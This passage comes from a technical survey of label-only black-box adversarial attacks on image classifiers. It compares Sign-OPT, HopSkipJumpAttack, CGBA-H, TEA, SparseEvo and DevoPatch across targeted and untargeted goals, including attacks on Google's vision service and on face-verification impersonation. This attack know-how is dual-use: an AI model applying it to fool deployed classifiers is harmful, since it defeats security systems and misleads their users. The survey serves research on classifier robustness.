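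On real images, tightening the limit soon makes the image lose its target label. The attack therefore alternates between tightening the limit and changing the image within it to strengthen the target class. To choose these changes, it uses the share of noisy copies that receive the target label in place of a score, estimates the gradient of this share from random changes to the image, and follows that gradient. If no step keeps the target label, the attack loosens the limit a little and then tightens it again by smaller amounts.

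Estimating a gradient this way multiplies the number of queries needed. If an attacker used 50 noisy copies for each of 50 trial images, one gradient estimate would take 2,500 queries. At that rate, the 2.7 million queries of the median attack would be enough for about 1,080 steps. HopSkipJumpAttack avoids the extra noise by taking its measurements exactly at the boundary, where a tiny change can alter the label.

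Only the paper's experiment on 100 ImageNet images was label-only. The attack that uses the top class's probability also starts from an image of the target class. The attack on Google's vision service is of this type because it used the returned scores. The attack that uses all the class probabilities starts from the original image, since it can raise the target class's probability from there.

### Opt and Sign-OPT

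Opt, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, minimises the boundary distance g(θ). It turns the direction θ slightly and measures whether the distance gets shorter. For a random change u and a small number β, the estimated slope is

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u

Each value of g takes a whole binary search.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces the comparison to one query. The attacker already knows g(θ), so they query the image at that distance in the turned direction. If the label satisfies the goal, the new direction is at least as good; otherwise, the attack assumes it is worse. The attack adds up many random changes, each with a plus or minus sign according to the answer, to estimate the direction in which g falls.

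This query has the same form as a sideways step in the Boundary Attack. For example, turning the ray from the original towards (10, 6) upwards by about 6 degrees and keeping the distance at 7.78 gives the image (6.2, 4.6), which is in D. The Boundary Attack would move to this image, whereas Sign-OPT only records that an upward turn helps and combines this with the results of other queries before it moves.

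The formulas work for both targeted and untargeted attacks once g measures the distance to the right region, but a targeted attack needs a direction in which that distance is finite. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, therefore started Sign-OPT in the direction of a random image of the target class. A wrong label can also mislead a targeted attack more easily, because the ray may have entered the target region nearer the original and already left it. In that case, the new direction was better.

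Their comparison shows that the ranking of two algorithms can depend on whether the attack is targeted. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had a smaller average distance than Sign-OPT in untargeted attacks on all four ImageNet networks, for example 57.3 against 79.2 on Inception-v3. In targeted attacks, Sign-OPT had the smaller distance on three of the four, with 87.7 against 95.3 on Inception-v3. All of these targeted results were still far from the original image.

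### What happens at a corner

In the four-class example, the first round of HopSkipJumpAttack reduced the distance to D to 6.09, but the second increases it to 6.81. At (3, 5.30) the edge of D is vertical, so the estimated direction points to the right. The step leads to (7.31, 5.30), and the line back to the original leaves D at (5.52, 4). The attack has moved past the corner from one edge of D to the other. This doesn't happen near a flat boundary, because there is no second edge.

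The later Tangent Attack of Ma, Guo and colleagues chooses the next image using an imaginary half-sphere around the current boundary point, on the adversarial side. It draws a line from the original that just touches the half-sphere, halving the radius until the point of contact is adversarial. It then moves to that point and runs a binary search back along the line towards the original. They prove that, if the boundary is flat, no other point on the half-sphere leads to a boundary point closer to the original. Unlike HopSkipJumpAttack, which moves straight away from the boundary, the Tangent Attack also moves partly towards the original.

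For curved boundaries, a generalised version replaces the half-sphere with half of an ellipsoid that is taller than it is wide. The point of contact then lies higher above the boundary, so the attack is more likely to clear a bulge without taking very short steps.

CGBA searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point. The semicircle bends towards the estimated perpendicular to the boundary. Every other point on it is closer to the original than the current point, so the distance can't increase. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the nearest boundary point in that plane, because an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. CGBA finds a point on the curve with the wrong label, then uses binary search along the curve to find the crossing.

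At a corner, following the semicircle to the crossing can take the attack too far along the second edge. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues therefore designed CGBA-H for targeted attacks. It first tries the point on the semicircle at an angle halfway between the current direction and the perpendicular. If that point doesn't have the target label, it halves the angle and tries again. From the first point that does, it runs a binary search straight towards the original.

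The next table applies the published rules to the four-class example, starting from the line to (10, 6) and assuming every estimated direction is exact. It gives the distance from the original after each round.

| Attack | Targeted at D: start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Untargeted: start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.78 | 6.09 | 6.81 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
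| Tangent Attack | 7.78 | 6.18 | 5.16 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGBA | 7.78 | 6.59 | 6.11 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CGBA-H | 7.78 | 6.09 | 5.62 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

In the untargeted attack, which meets a flat edge, CGBA reaches the nearest point in a single round. CGBA-H does better than CGBA in the targeted attack, which meets a corner. Two rounds at one corner are too few to rank the methods in general. For instance, the Tangent Attack's good result depends partly on the radius it happens to reach after three attempts.

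### CGBA and CGBA-H on real networks

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues tested 1,000 images for the untargeted goal and 1,000 pairs for the targeted goal on each of four ImageNet networks. These are the median L2 distances on ResNet-50, with the generalised version of the Tangent Attack:

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.3 | 34.6 | 8.0 |
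| Targeted | Tangent Attack | 63.1 | 31.9 | 7.9 |
| Targeted | CGBA | 79.0 | 41.7 | 5.4 |
| Targeted | CGBA-H | 56.0 | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Untargeted | CGBA | 6.0 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Untargeted | CGBA-H | 5.8 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

CGBA and CGBA-H perform about equally well in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks CGBA-H reaches half the distance of CGBA after 5,000 queries. In one of the paper's examples, CGBA-H starts from a photograph of a bee-eater and works towards one of a spoonbill. The distance was 41.6 after 1,000 queries, 8.1 after 5,000 and 4.3 after 10,000. A distance of 4.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 3 grey levels per value.

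Comparing CGBA with CGBA-H is fairer than comparing either with older attacks, because both versions draw their random changes from low-frequency patterns. QEBA-F does too, but the paper doesn't list HopSkipJumpAttack or the Tangent Attack among the methods that do. Part of the lead over those two may therefore come from the smaller search space. Even with this advantage, CGBA was behind both of them at 5,000 queries in the targeted tests.

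### Are the boundaries of target classes more curved?

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the boundary. They argue that an untargeted attack usually meets a nearly flat boundary, while a targeted attack meets a narrow region with a strongly curved edge. To show this, they traced the boundary in one plane for each of five untargeted and five targeted attacks. The pictures fit the argument, but ten traces are a small sample.

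Ma, Guo and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their tests, the simple Tangent Attack, which assumes a flat boundary, outperformed the generalised version in targeted attacks but did worse in untargeted ones. They suggest that a target region's boundary is locally smoother because the region is narrower and more scattered.

Their evidence for this is weak because the two versions performed almost identically. On Inception-v3 after 10,000 queries, the average distances were 25.57 and 25.59 in targeted attacks and 7.79 and 7.76 in untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the generalised version did better on two of four networks in the targeted tests, which contradicts the pattern. The difference between CGBA and CGBA-H is far larger and appears on all four networks, so the evidence favours the view that targeted attacks meet more strongly curved boundaries.

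But distance may explain part of this. Targeted attacks spend most of their queries much farther from the original than untargeted attacks do, and Reza, Rahmati and colleagues note that a boundary looks more curved from the original when the attack is still far away. Their results fit this. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, CGBA-H was ahead after 1,000 queries, at 8.4 against 10.6, but slightly behind after 20,000. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, its advantage over CGBA shrank from a factor of 1.9 at 5,000 queries to 1.3 at 20,000. A method that switches rules according to the shape of the boundary might therefore work better than one that switches according to whether the attack is targeted.

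TtBA, a more recent geometric attack, does some of this. According to Liu and colleagues, it combines the current direction with the estimated perpendicular, updates the mixture by a "two-third" rule, and uses the boundary's curvature to detect when it is stuck at a point that is only locally the nearest. They rank it as the most efficient of the attacks that estimate a perpendicular.

Parts of these attacks can also be combined. Ma, Guo and colleagues replaced the step in QEBA-S with their tangent step, which reduced the average distance in targeted attacks on Inception-v3 from 79.6 to 75.6 after 1,000 queries and from 18.4 to 17.8 after 10,000.

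### Choosing among several starting directions

An attacker with more than one target image can begin by comparing the lines to all of them. In the four-class example, suppose the attacker has searched the line to (6, 8) and found distance 5. To check the image at (10, 6), they query the point at distance 5 on its line, which is (4.3, 2.6). The classifier labels it B, so the attacker drops this line after one query. If they had searched the line to (10, 6) first, they would have found distance 7.78. The classifier would then have labelled the point at that distance towards (6, 8) as D, and a second binary search would have been worthwhile.

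Reza, Rahmati and colleagues apply such a comparison to images of the target class before the main attack begins. Using fifty target images instead of one reduced the starting distance from about 85 to below 55 and took about 110 extra queries, or roughly two per image. Fifty full binary searches would take far more, and HopSkipJumpAttack uses slightly more than 110 queries in its first round alone. Both CGBA and CGBA-H then converged faster, even counting the extra queries. The main results above don't include this gain because they used one random target image per attack. The researchers point out that older attacks could use the same start.

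## Using the content of the target image

HopSkipJumpAttack and CGBA-H use the target image only as a starting point and follow the same procedure whatever it shows. Other targeted attacks also use the image's content. They assume that a few features, such as a dalmatian's spotted coat, determine the label, so the attacker can replace the rest of the target image with the matching parts of the original at little risk of losing that label.

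Most of these attacks produce, at some stage, an image of the form

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ x_t

Here x is the original image, x_t is the target image, M is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The result shows the target image where M is 1 and the original where M is 0. The blend in a binary search is the special case in which M is the same everywhere. If the assumption is right, M can be 0 over most of the picture and the model will still return the target class.

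The four-class example shows that this can fail. Suppose the attacker wants class D and has a target image at (6, 8). Restoring the original image's first value gives (0, 8), which the classifier labels C, and restoring its second value gives (6, 0), which the classifier labels B. Either result is enough for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack on D has to keep both of the target image's values. An attacker who wants class C and starts from (0.5, 3) can restore the first value, because (0, 3) is still in C.

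### Working where the two images differ

Brunner and colleagues' biased Boundary Attack was an early attack that used the target image's content. They search ImageNet's validation set for the image of the target class that is closest to the original, and find the decision boundary between the two in fewer than ten queries. They then run the Boundary Attack, changing only how it draws its random sideways steps.

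One change replaces independent noise at every pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer artists use for textures. Another uses the gradient of a surrogate model. The change that uses the target image is a mask, M = |x′ − x|, where x′ is the current image and x is the original. The attack recomputes the mask at each step and multiplies the noise by it. This suppresses the noise where the current image already matches the original, because the attack would later have to undo any change there. The mask helped most when the target image and the original had similar backgrounds, as in an attack that started from an image of a retriever and moved towards one of a snowplough.

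The table gives success rates for targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the L2 threshold of 25.89 described earlier.

| Changes to the Boundary Attack | Success within 5,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17% | 33% |
| mask | 22% | 44% |
| smooth noise | 31% | 57% |
| smooth noise and mask | 46% | 80% |
| smooth noise, mask and surrogate | 48% | 85% |

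At 15,000 queries, the mask adds 11 percentage points on its own and 23 on top of smooth noise. But it uses content crudely, because it marks where the two pictures differ without identifying which differences make the model output "retriever". Brunner and colleagues suggested concentrating the changes on the most salient features of the target class, but left this for later work.

### Pasting part of the target image onto the original

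Brunner, Diehl and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, applied a similar idea to the starting point. Their method cuts salient patches, the parts that matter most for recognition, from images of the target class and pastes them onto the original to produce 50 candidates. The attacker queries the candidates in order of distance from the original, closest first, and starts the attack from the first one that receives the target label.

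The main attack can start much closer to the original image when only a patch of the target image is pasted into it, because the L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of changed values. If the patch covers a tenth of the picture, and the two images differ as much there as elsewhere, the starting distance is √0.1, or about 32%, of the distance to the full target image.

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the new start reduced the median number of queries from 5,485 to 1,541, and tuning the attack's settings reduced it further to 1,028. The baseline was the biased Boundary Attack with smooth noise and the mask, which already started from the closest target-class image. Adding a surrogate model to that baseline had lowered the median only to 5,432, so the new start saved far more queries than this surrogate did.

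The gain is harder to interpret if parts of the patch remain in the final image, because a small, sharp picture can stay within an L2 threshold and still be easy to see. The later steps of the attack may fade the patch, but the median number of queries doesn't show how often this happens.

### Keeping the edges

TEA, short for Targeted Edge-informed Attack, is the attack of Swaminathan and Akgün. It keeps the outlines of the target image for as long as possible and moves the smooth areas first. In the bee-eater example, the bird's contours stay while the plain background turns into the background of the spoonbill photograph. The attack has four stages:

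1. **Edge mask.** A Sobel filter measures how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, s_x and s_y, and combines them as √(s_x² + s_y²). Pixels where this strength lies between two thresholds count as edges. Blurring the map of edges gives a soft mask E, which is highest at the edges and falls gradually towards 0 in smooth areas.
2. **Global blend.** The attack moves the whole picture towards the original, but moves edges less: x′ ← x′ + α(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − E). If α is 0.1, a pixel in a clear sky moves 10% of the way, whereas one on an outline with E = 0.9 moves only 1%. The step grows by 10% after each success, and the first wrong label ends this stage.
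3. **Patch-wise blend.** The attack picks a square of random size in a region where the two images still differ strongly, and moves its contents towards the original. The change is strongest at the centre of the square and fades towards its border, which avoids creating new edges. The attack keeps the change only if the model still returns the target class, and stops after 25 failures in a row.
4. **Hand-over.** CGBA-H continues from the resulting image.

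In the bee-eater example, the global blend reduced the distance by about 20% in 15 queries. Across 1,000 image pairs, the hand-over came after an average of 554 to 602 queries, depending on the network.

TEA needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance between the target image and the original by 60%. The next fastest attack, AHA, which adapts its search to earlier successes and failures, needed 845. But after a 60% reduction, the image still differs greatly from the original. Between 200 and 300 queries, TEA's median distance on ResNet-50 fell from 59.7 to 53.0, or from 39 to 35 grey levels per value.

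The lead disappears as the budget grows. These are median L2 distances on two of the four networks, and TEA's column includes the refinement by CGBA-H:

| Network | Queries | CGBA-H alone | AHA | TEA, then CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 58.8 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 20,000 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
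| Vision transformer | 1,000 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 38.5 |
| Vision transformer | 5,000 | 18.6 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Vision transformer | 10,000 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer | 20,000 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

After 1,000 queries, TEA's result was about a fifth closer to the original than the next best attack's on all four networks. After 5,000, it was roughly level with the best other attack. After 20,000, it was slightly ahead of CGBA-H used alone on two networks and slightly behind on the other two, while plain CGBA did best on the vision transformer, with a distance of 4.3. Using the content of the target image therefore saved queries early on but made little difference to the final distance.

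Some of the paper's comparisons are unreliable. It reports a median distance of 79.6 for HopSkipJumpAttack on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, although other groups had earlier measured 11.0 and 8.0. Its figures for CGBA-H agree well with those of Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, so CGBA-H is the better baseline. A separate table for the first 600 queries seems to have the columns for CGBA, CGBA-H and AHA mixed up in several rows. On ResNet-50, for instance, CGBA's distance drops from 87.2 to 71.1 between 200 and 300 queries, while CGBA-H's rises from 79.3 to 86.2.

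The same table also makes TEA's lead on the vision transformer uncertain. It lists AHA's median distance from the original image as 44.5 after 554 queries, close to TEA's 43.4, but the table of longer runs lists AHA at 49.5 after 1,000 queries. AHA's distance should not have grown that much with more queries.

It's also unclear how much protecting the edges helps. Swaminathan and Akgün argue that the early layers of image networks respond to edges, and that shape still helps to predict the class when texture is suppressed. For the second point they cite Geirhos and colleagues, who describe networks trained on ImageNet as "biased towards texture" in their title. Such a bias weakens the case for protecting outlines, though a Sobel filter also picks up the borders of spots and stripes. Swaminathan and Akgün don't include a run without the edge mask, which would show whether the gain comes from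 protecting the edges or from moving the picture patch by patch. They also don't compare TEA with the copy-and-paste start.

### Choosing individual pixels

TEA and the biased Boundary Attack are designed to bring every pixel value as close as possible to the original's. A sparse attack is designed to leave as many pixels as possible unchanged, even if the rest change a lot. It minimizes the L0 distance, which is the number of pixels or pixel values that differ. The mask M then contains only zeros and ones.

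*Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, a label-only attack of this kind. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so it has 2⁵⁰,¹⁷⁶ possible masks, far too many to try. SparseEvo instead evolves a population of masks. It combines and randomly alters existing masks to make new ones, builds the image that each new mask describes, and queries the model with that image. It keeps masks that restore more of the original while the model still gives a label that satisfies the attack's goal.

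SparseEvo keeps every retained pixel at its full value from the starting image. In the four-class example, it would stay at (6, 8), an L2 distance of 10 from the original, because D needs both values. An attack that can shrink both values would reach (3, 4), at distance 5.

Vo and colleagues report that SparseEvo competes with white-box attacks on ImageNet within a limited query budget. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, re-ran it for both goals as a baseline for their own sparse attack, with 100 images per goal on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet. The table gives the median share of the image that still differed from the original:

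| Images and network | Goal | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | untargeted | 500 | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | targeted | 2,000 | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | untargeted | 5,000 | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | targeted | 20,000 | 0.70% | 0.34% |

On a 224 × 224 image, SparseEvo's targeted attack changed about 350 pixels and its untargeted attack about 115, even though the targeted attack used four times as many queries. On CIFAR-10, where there are only nine possible targets, the larger query budget was enough to offset the added difficulty of a targeted attack. SparseEvo's figures come from a competing method's paper and may understate its performance.

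Part of the gap between targeted and untargeted results probably comes from the starting images. A targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class, which differs from the original at nearly every value, while an untargeted attack can start from scattered noise that leaves most of the image unchanged. Pointwise, an older method that greedily restores original values, left 66% of the image changed after 20,000 targeted queries on ImageNet, but only 0.16% after 5,000 untargeted ones.

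The experiments with RLGPA also test whether some parts of the target image matter more than others. RLGPA restores values in groups, using several rules to choose the order. One rule starts with values that are already similar in the target image and the original. When Zhou and colleagues used only this rule in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a median of 173 of the 3,072 values still differed after 2,000 queries. With a rule that favours values whose restoration had kept the target label in earlier tests, the median was only 28. Whether a value can be restored therefore depends much more on its importance to the model than on how much it differs from the original. This supports the shared assumption and suggests that an attacker can find the important values from labels alone.

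### Choosing one rectangle

DevoPatch, from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a single rectangle as its mask. It pastes that part of the target image onto the same position in the original, then tries to shrink the rectangle. The attack searches for only four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. A 224 × 224 image has roughly 620 million possible rectangles, a tiny fraction of the number of masks available to SparseEvo.

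The attack starts with ten large rectangles. In each round it takes the best one, adds the difference between two others, and shifts each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1 at random. The new rectangle replaces the largest one in the population if it is smaller and the model gives the target label. The untargeted attack takes its rectangle from a random image of another class and accepts any wrong label.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images on three kinds of network: ResNet-152, a convolutional network; ViT-B, a vision transformer; and Mixer-B, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The table gives the average area of the final rectangle.

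| Network | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B | 13.8% | 26.0% |
| Mixer-B | 14.8% | 25.5% |

The success rate was 100% in every case, but there was no limit on the rectangles' area. In both the targeted and untargeted attacks, the rectangles stopped shrinking after about 1,250 to 1,350 queries. The targeted search stopped at about twice the area, so the similar query counts don't mean the two attacks were equally difficult.

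A longer search helped the targeted attack only a little. With a setting that spread new rectangles more widely, the attack on ResNet-152 kept improving for about 7,000 queries. The untargeted area fell from 10.0% to 6.9%, a reduction of almost a third, but the targeted area fell only from 23.8% to 21.2%. A likely reason is that, however good the search is, the rectangle has to contain enough of the target object for the model to recognise it.

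Tests with plain-coloured target images support this explanation. In untargeted attacks, a white, blue, green, yellow or pink rectangle almost always succeeded, but it had to cover 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture, compared with 10.0% for a piece of a photograph. In targeted attacks, plain colours almost always failed. The paper reports success rates between 0.07 and 0.12, and it is unclear whether these are fractions or percentages, but even 12% would be very low. The content of the target image therefore helps only modestly in causing a misclassification, but it is nearly essential for producing a chosen class with this method.

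The choice of target photograph mattered less on average. Five random draws of target images on ResNet-152 gave mean targeted areas between 22.2% and 23.8%. Photographs the researchers collected from the internet worked about as well as ImageNet's own, with areas of 25.6% and 24.1% respectively. These are averages over many pairs, so they could hide large differences between target images for a single original.

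On face verification, impersonation needed a larger patch than dodging on all three models. With photographs from LFW, the patch areas for impersonation and dodging were 12.3% and 11.1% on ArcFace, 11.4% and 7.0% on CosFace, and 12.4% and 6.6% on FaceNet. Dong and colleagues had found that dodging needed larger changes than impersonation in verification when the changes were small and spread over the whole face. Pasting is different because the attacker has to include enough of another person's face in the image.

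### How the assumption fares on different networks

The success of these attacks doesn't seem to depend on one type of network. After 1,000 queries, TEA had about the same lead on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, though AHA's figures on the transformer are in doubt. DevoPatch's targeted rectangles covered about a quarter of the picture on all three networks it was tested on.

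The results for SparseEvo vary more. Zhou and colleagues counted an ImageNet attack as successful if it changed at most 0.5% of the image. With 5,000 untargeted queries, SparseEvo succeeded on 72% of images on ResNet-50 and 93% on a vision transformer. With 20,000 targeted queries, it succeeded on 29% on ResNet-50 and 15.5% on the transformer, so the transformer was easier to attack than ResNet-50 only in the untargeted tests. RLGPA reached 75.5% and 73% in the same targeted tests, which shows that small enough sets of pixels exist for most images on both networks. SparseEvo's low targeted rates are therefore mainly due to its search method.

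The pixel and rectangle attacks give very different estimates of how much of the target image is needed to produce its class. SparseEvo needed 0.70% of the pixels for a targeted attack on ResNet-50, whereas DevoPatch needed 23.8% of the area on ResNet-152, or 34 times as much. The networks, images and budgets differ, but these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 34. A few hundred scattered pixels can produce a label that would require a much larger area if the pixels had to be adjacent. Both results fit the claim that a small part of the target image is enough, but only the rectangle result fits the more intuitive version, in which that part is a recognisable piece of the object.

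### A fooled model or a picture of two things

This difference matters for the objection that an image showing both objects should not count as adversarial. The objection clearly applies when a quarter of a cat picture is an unaltered piece of a dalmatian photograph. The change is also large. If the two images typically differ by 0.35 at each value, replacing a rectangle that covers 23.8% of the picture gives an L2 distance of about 66, while replacing 0.70% of the pixels gives about 11.

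Chen, Li and colleagues provide evidence that the model is responding to the pasted object. They used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to a class's score, and the highlights for the target class centred on the patch. Two defences that process images to remove adversarial patches had almost no effect, with the targeted area staying between 23.6% and 23.8%. The researchers suggest this is because the patch is part of a natural photograph rather than a pattern computed from gradients.

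Their patches also transferred to other networks more often than patches from GAP, a white-box attack. A targeted patch made for one network produced the target label on another in 10% to 20% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% for GAP patches of the same size and position. A second network is more likely to classify a real piece of a dalmatian as "dalmatian" than it is a computed pattern.

Still, the patches failed to carry over to other networks at least four times out of five. DevoPatch trims each rectangle until it's barely enough to fool one network, so another may give more weight to the cat. One useful test would be to paste the final rectangle onto a plain grey background. If the model still outputs "dalmatian", the patch shows the class by itself. If it doesn't, the label depends on some combination of the patch and the original image that a person might not expect.

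A sparse result is harder to dismiss as a picture of two things, because a few hundred scattered pixels are unlikely to show a dog, though they may be visible as coloured specks. For TEA, the strength of the objection depends on the query budget. At a distance of 41 after 1,000 queries, the preserved outlines of the target image may still be visible. After CGBA-H has reduced the distance to about 4, or 3 grey levels per value, they should be very hard to see.

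Brunner and colleagues addressed the problem in their success criterion when they attacked Google's vision service. They wanted the service to label a picture of a person as a bear. The top label had to contain the word "bear", so "grizzly bear" and "brown bear" also counted. None of the returned labels could contain "face", "facial expression", "skin" or "person", so a picture in which the service recognised both a person and a bear would have failed. After 346 queries, they had an image for which the service returned only "Bear", "Carnivore" and "Grizzly Bear".

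They also ran an untargeted attack on a street scene. The criterion excluded "pedestrian" and related words such as "walking" and "clothes" from the returned labels, but did not require any particular new label. After 1,000 queries, the service returned mostly kinds of car, along with "Fun". In both tests, the criterion checked the service's full list of labels, not just the top one, but the attack used only the criterion's yes-or-no result.

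Brunner and colleagues describe the change to the bear image as still visible but small enough to fool an unsuspecting person. This description is their own judgement, since they show one image for each test and report no study with viewers. The banned words ensure that the service no longer reports a person, but they don't measure whether a viewer would also notice a bear.

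## Why the targeted goal costs more, and how far it depends on the target

With the same attack and query budget, a targeted attack usually ends farther from the original image than an untargeted one. The targeted distance can be about 1.3 to 30 times the untargeted distance, depending on the images, the attack and the number of queries.

### HopSkipJumpAttack with both goals

Chen and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted versions of HopSkipJumpAttack on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on 100 images from ImageNet. MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels. For each targeted attack, they drew the target class at random from the wrong labels and started from one random image of that class. The table gives median L2 distances on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNets for the other datasets.

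| Images | Queries | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 2.46 | 3.26 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | 20,000 | 1.48 | 1.96 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 2.53 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 6.12 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
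| ImageNet | 1,000 | 9.75 | 71.99 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 2.30 | 38.79 | 17 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 0.84 | 10.95 | 13 |

On CIFAR-10, the median change after 20,000 queries is below one grey level per value for both attacks, so the gap between them is not visible. On ImageNet, the targeted change is still about 7 grey levels per value, compared with about half a grey level for the untargeted one.

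Measured in queries, the gap is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the targeted attack needed 20,000 queries to get as close as the untargeted attack did in 5,000. On ImageNet, the targeted attack with 20,000 queries did not quite match the untargeted attack with 1,000. Judging by eye from randomly selected images, Chen and colleagues estimate that a good result on CIFAR-10 takes about 500 queries for an untargeted attack and 1,000 to 2,000 for a targeted one. On ImageNet, they estimate about 1,000 for an untargeted attack and 10,000 to 20,000 for a targeted one.

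The ratio also depends on when the attacks stop. On CIFAR-100, it is 31 after 1,000 queries because the untargeted attack has nearly finished while the targeted one is still far from finishing. With more queries, the targeted attack catches up. On ImageNet, the ratio rises at first because the untargeted attack improves much faster early on.

### The part of the gap that must exist

The untargeted distance is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted distances, and a randomly chosen class is usually not the nearest. In the four-class example, classes B, C and D are at distances of 1, 2 and 5 from the original. A random target is therefore 2.67 away on average, so even a perfect attack would have a ratio of targeted to untargeted distance of 2.67.

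Estimating this ratio for real networks requires attacks that find nearly the smallest possible change for both goals. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack with very large query budgets and compared it with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. The table converts their median squared errors to grey levels per value, assuming the errors were computed on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Boundary Attack, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | Ratio | White-box, untargeted | White-box, targeted | Ratio |
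|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.3 | 20.6 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 17.7 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 2.4 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet (VGG-19) | 0.14 | 0.80 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 3.2 |

The white-box attack can follow gradients for either goal, so a lack of information doesn't explain its gap. DeepFool, another white-box attack, found even smaller untargeted changes on VGG-19, about 0.11 grey levels, which would make the ratio 5.5. The unavoidable gap for a random target on ImageNet is therefore probably a factor of about 3 to 6, though none of these attacks is certain to find the smallest change.

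HopSkipJumpAttack's ratio of 13 is well above that range, so much of the gap between its targeted and untargeted distances comes from an unfinished targeted search. Chen and colleagues cite an average targeted distance of 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, about an eleventh of the 10.95 that HopSkipJumpAttack reached after 20,000 queries. The untargeted search was also unfinished, since its median distance on ResNet-50 was 0.84, whereas the Boundary Attack eventually reached about 0.12 on the same type of network.

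A better search narrows the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H's targeted medians were about 10, 14 and 6.5 times its untargeted ones after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, so its final ratio is half that of HopSkipJumpAttack. But on MNIST, HopSkipJumpAttack's ratio stayed at 1.3 throughout, and the Boundary Attack had the same ratio on a different network, so nearly all of the gap there seems unavoidable.

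### When the targeted result is closer

In some MNIST results, however, targeted attacks had smaller median distances than untargeted ones. After 1,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's median distance was 5.41 for targeted attacks and 6.14 for untargeted ones, and Opt's medians were 4.84 and 6.79. With the L∞ distance, Opt's targeted median was still smaller after 20,000 queries, at 0.325 against 0.545.

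The untargeted goal can't have been harder here, so the untargeted searches must have missed smaller changes that existed. This is probably because they started from noise, which differs from the original almost everywhere, while the targeted attacks started from another handwritten digit, which is mostly black like the original. HopSkipJumpAttack, which searches better, had a smaller median change for the untargeted goal than for the targeted one in every test.

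### More classes and smaller regions

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 is a fairly clean test of how the number of classes affects the attacks, because the images are the same size and Chen and colleagues used the same types of network for both. On the ResNets, going from 10 to 100 classes reduced the untargeted distance after 20,000 queries from 0.13 to 0.06, but raised the targeted distance from 0.21 to 0.29. On the DenseNets, the untargeted distance fell from 0.12 to 0.08 and the targeted distance rose from 0.19 to 0.26.

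More classes therefore seem to widen the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks, because some wrong class is more likely to be close by, while a randomly chosen class tends to be harder to reach. The test is imperfect because CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which can change what a network learns.

The target region's smaller size explains why random noise rarely lands in the target class, but not why a targeted attack that already starts there has trouble getting close to the original image. If the corner of region D in the four-class example moved from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the region would keep its shape and size but be ten times as far from the original. Size and distance may be correlated in real networks, but the published medians aren't enough to separate their effects.

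### Does the distant start explain it?

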